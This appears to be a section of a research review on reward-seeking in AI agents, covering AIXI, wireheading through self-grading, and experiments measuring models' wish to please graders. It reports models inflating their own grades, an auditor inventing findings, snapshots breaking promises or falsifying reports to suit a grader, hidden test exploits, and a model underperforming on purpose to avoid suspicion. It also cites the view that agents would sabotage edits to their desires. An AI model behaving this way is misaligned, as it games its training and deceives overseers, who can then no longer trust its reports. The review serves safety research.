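The second case is relevant to Turner's 2025 note. An agent that learns everything from scratch may master its tasks before it has any concept of reward. A pretrained language model starts with concepts of both its tasks and reward, so it may lack the protection that learning the tasks first would give.

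The learning process may mainly credit whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, and the reward signal itself arrives too late for that, so the agent is more likely to come to desire other things. Byrnes therefore expects at most a weak drive for reward, meaning that the agent prefers more reward, other things being equal, but also cares about other things. AIXI has what he calls the strong drive, meaning that it cares only about reward. He advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button, but he doesn't think the robot would necessarily grab it. He also suggests that developers might find the concept of the reward signal inside an agent's model of the world and keep its desirability neutral. Like Pope, he expects a self-aware agent to want by default to sabotage whatever edits its desires.

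A participant in a later forum discussion, who had done research on dopamine, thought that people do optimise reward, but badly, because they judge a plan by roughly adding up a few vivid outcomes. People sacrifice their lives for others and say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, which seems to suggest that they pursue the things that have rewarded them and not reward itself. The participant's explanation was that the suffering of an abandoned family is more vivid to them than years of future pleasure in the machine. On this view, a more rational agent would come closer to maximising reward. The participant offered this as theory, without an experiment that could distinguish it from Byrnes's account.

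### Whether powerful agents converge towards AIXI

Turner dismissed AIXI because he thought real systems don't approach it. AIXI Labs began in July 2026 with the opposite belief, that agents which keep learning and count reward over a long horizon "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful.

The founders say this claim needs to be more rigorous. They are unsure what path the convergence takes and how close it gets. Their open questions include how an embedded agent reasons about itself as it improves, and how limits on computing power affect its preference for simple hypotheses. Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally holds the more modest view that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. AIXI would then be worth studying even if no real system ever converged on it.

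The commenter who thought that AIXI solves the wrong problem, and preferred assistance games, found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that approaches something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train will follow such a sequence as they become more capable. Companies have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in separate episodes, with a relatively secure reward channel. The commenter expected them to keep to this approach because it lets them communicate what they want fairly well. A single episode is relatively easy to judge, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. More persuasive evidence that trained systems will approach AIXI would be a sequence of agents that starts with these methods and ends with one that disregards what its trainers meant.

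In the same discussion, a member of AIXI Labs called language models the best known approximation to AIXI. Like Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses for prediction, a pretrained model predicts the next symbol from those before it. But nothing in its architecture corresponds to the maximum over actions in AIXI's formula, so any search for reward would have to come from training. AIXI Labs says it would, if anything, advise against training language models by reinforcement learning to make them more like AIXI.

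### Models that grade themselves

Experiments can show a trained model interfering with the channel that delivers its score, exploiting a score that measures the wrong thing, or trying to do whatever it believes its grader wants. AIXI would do any of these if it expected more reward as a result, so none of them is enough to identify an agent like AIXI.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the channel by letting models grade their own work. They first prove a result about an agent that can always take an action that brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work brings at most *r* < 1 on average. If future rewards lose value by a factor γ per step, the two options compare as follows:

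$$\underbrace{1+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{tamper}}-\underbrace{\Bigl(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)}_{\text{work, at best}}=1-r>0$$

An agent that works honestly gets less reward now than one that tampers, and it can't make up the difference later because tampering already gives the maximum reward at every later step. The proof assumes that tampering has none of the drawbacks, such as a risk of failure, ruin or discovery, that counted against it in the earlier AIXI examples.

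The experiment used REINFORCE to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the "honest" condition, the models also graded themselves, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third condition, the models' own grade was the reward.

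When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade for summaries exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. The models were therefore overconfident even without control over the reward, and that control accounts for the remaining 0.37. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

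This is control of the reward channel, but the experimenters gave the model that control. The model wrote its own reward as part of every answer, so it didn't have to discover how its reward worked or plan a way to reach it. Turner's account explains the result as well as AIXI does. A high grade brings a high reward, so REINFORCE makes high grades more likely, whether or not the model represents the link between the two.

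Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the direct pressure to give high ratings. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9. Each rating was used as the reward for the answer, while the rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number. Training therefore favoured answers the model rated highly. In half of the 60 runs, the model was told, when asked for a rating, that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

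One run ended with the model describing its answer as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10". The answer earned its reward by praising itself, which exploits a faulty score. Other runs ended with claims of human-like feelings, love of the universe or strings of hyphenated nonsense. The same procedure, starting model and prompts led to very different results, which fits Turner's view that a reward process doesn't dictate a single aim. But each model supplied its own rewards, so the rewards also came to differ between runs. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project.

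Rosu and Wang (2026) also encountered faulty scores in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first tried one score for how concerning the findings were and another for investigations of models with a planted behaviour. With these scores, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

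They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with nothing to find. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and the auditor raised very few false alarms. The better scoring method largely solved the problem, but it would not have done so for an agent like AIXI that knew a safe way to control the judge.

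### Models that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

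To measure it, they changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed. They trained the models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that presented the grader's preference as fact. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't copy an example. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

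A model might also infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Each test therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one way of writing a list in the programming language Python and that users preferred another, while a second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the first style, *G* the grader and *D* the other party, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate of }f\,(G\text{ prefers }f,\;D\text{ opposes it})-\text{rate of }f\,(D\text{ prefers }f,\;G\text{ opposes it})$$

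If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, adds that a cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which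 Redwood had expected because the model had picked up only a weak tendency to cheat.

They then applied the method to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

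In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without the tool. Some snapshots had learned that the grader rewards completion no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
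|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, and the difference between the two beliefs was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one. The early snapshot broke its promise less often under both beliefs than before it saw the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either rate alone.

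These results show a wish to please the grader, by their definition. The models used a forbidden tool or changed their coding style, but did not interfere with the channel or the grading process. The experiment also did not separate the grader's approval from the number that approval produces, which is the distinction between the magic box and the camera. A model that wanted either one would have broken the promise.

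Other reported cases come closer to interference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Both models interfered with a test, and the second also concealed it, as a reward maximiser would if it expected people to object. But neither report shows that the model's overall aim was to maximise reward.

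Researchers have also found signs that models represent graders internally. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, which goes beyond Turner's picture of a network that is trained by rewards without having to think about them.

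### Which motives training favours

A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that other motives are at least as plausible, could produce similar behaviour in training and carry different risks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for all motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. It says that current systems routinely write expected test answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems, but that their motives are still somewhat incoherent. AIXI's aim is perfectly coherent, so a system that strongly resembled AIXI in one test might not in another.

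Højmark and colleagues point out that a skilled reward-seeker can earn as much reward as a model that shares its developers' intentions, which makes the motive hard to train away. This doesn't by itself explain why reward-seeking would increase, since training doesn't favour either of two motives that earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore considers a motive's starting probability as well as the reward it leads to, and compares this to updating a prior on evidence. Pretraining could matter because it raises the starting probability of thoughts about graders.

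*Physics of RL* proposes that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. In its mathematical toy model, reward-seeking prevails even from a low starting probability if the tasks are varied enough.

A rough count shows why this could happen. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes, divided equally among *n* kinds of task. A habit that works for one kind of task comes up in every episode of that kind, so training strengthens it in 10,000/*n* episodes. Reasoning about what the grader wants works for every kind but comes up in only one episode in 100, so training strengthens it in 100 episodes.

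| Kinds of task (*n*) | Times training strengthens each habit | Times it strengthens reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

If such reasoning were ten times rarer at the start, reaching the same balance would take ten times as many kinds of task. The count leaves out that reasoning comes up more often as training strengthens it, which would speed up the process. It also leaves out other aims that work for every kind of task, such as "do what the user asked". Training on varied tasks therefore favours general motives over narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over a general wish to help.

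*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. It concerns how traits spread, so it doesn't show that any model has interfered with its reward channel, but it could help developers find out which parts of training encourage models to please their graders.

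The growth in reward-seeking may not be a general effect of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reward-seeking did not increase. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, as the hypothesis about variety would suggest, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to that model's training run. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the amount and variety of training separately in the same model.
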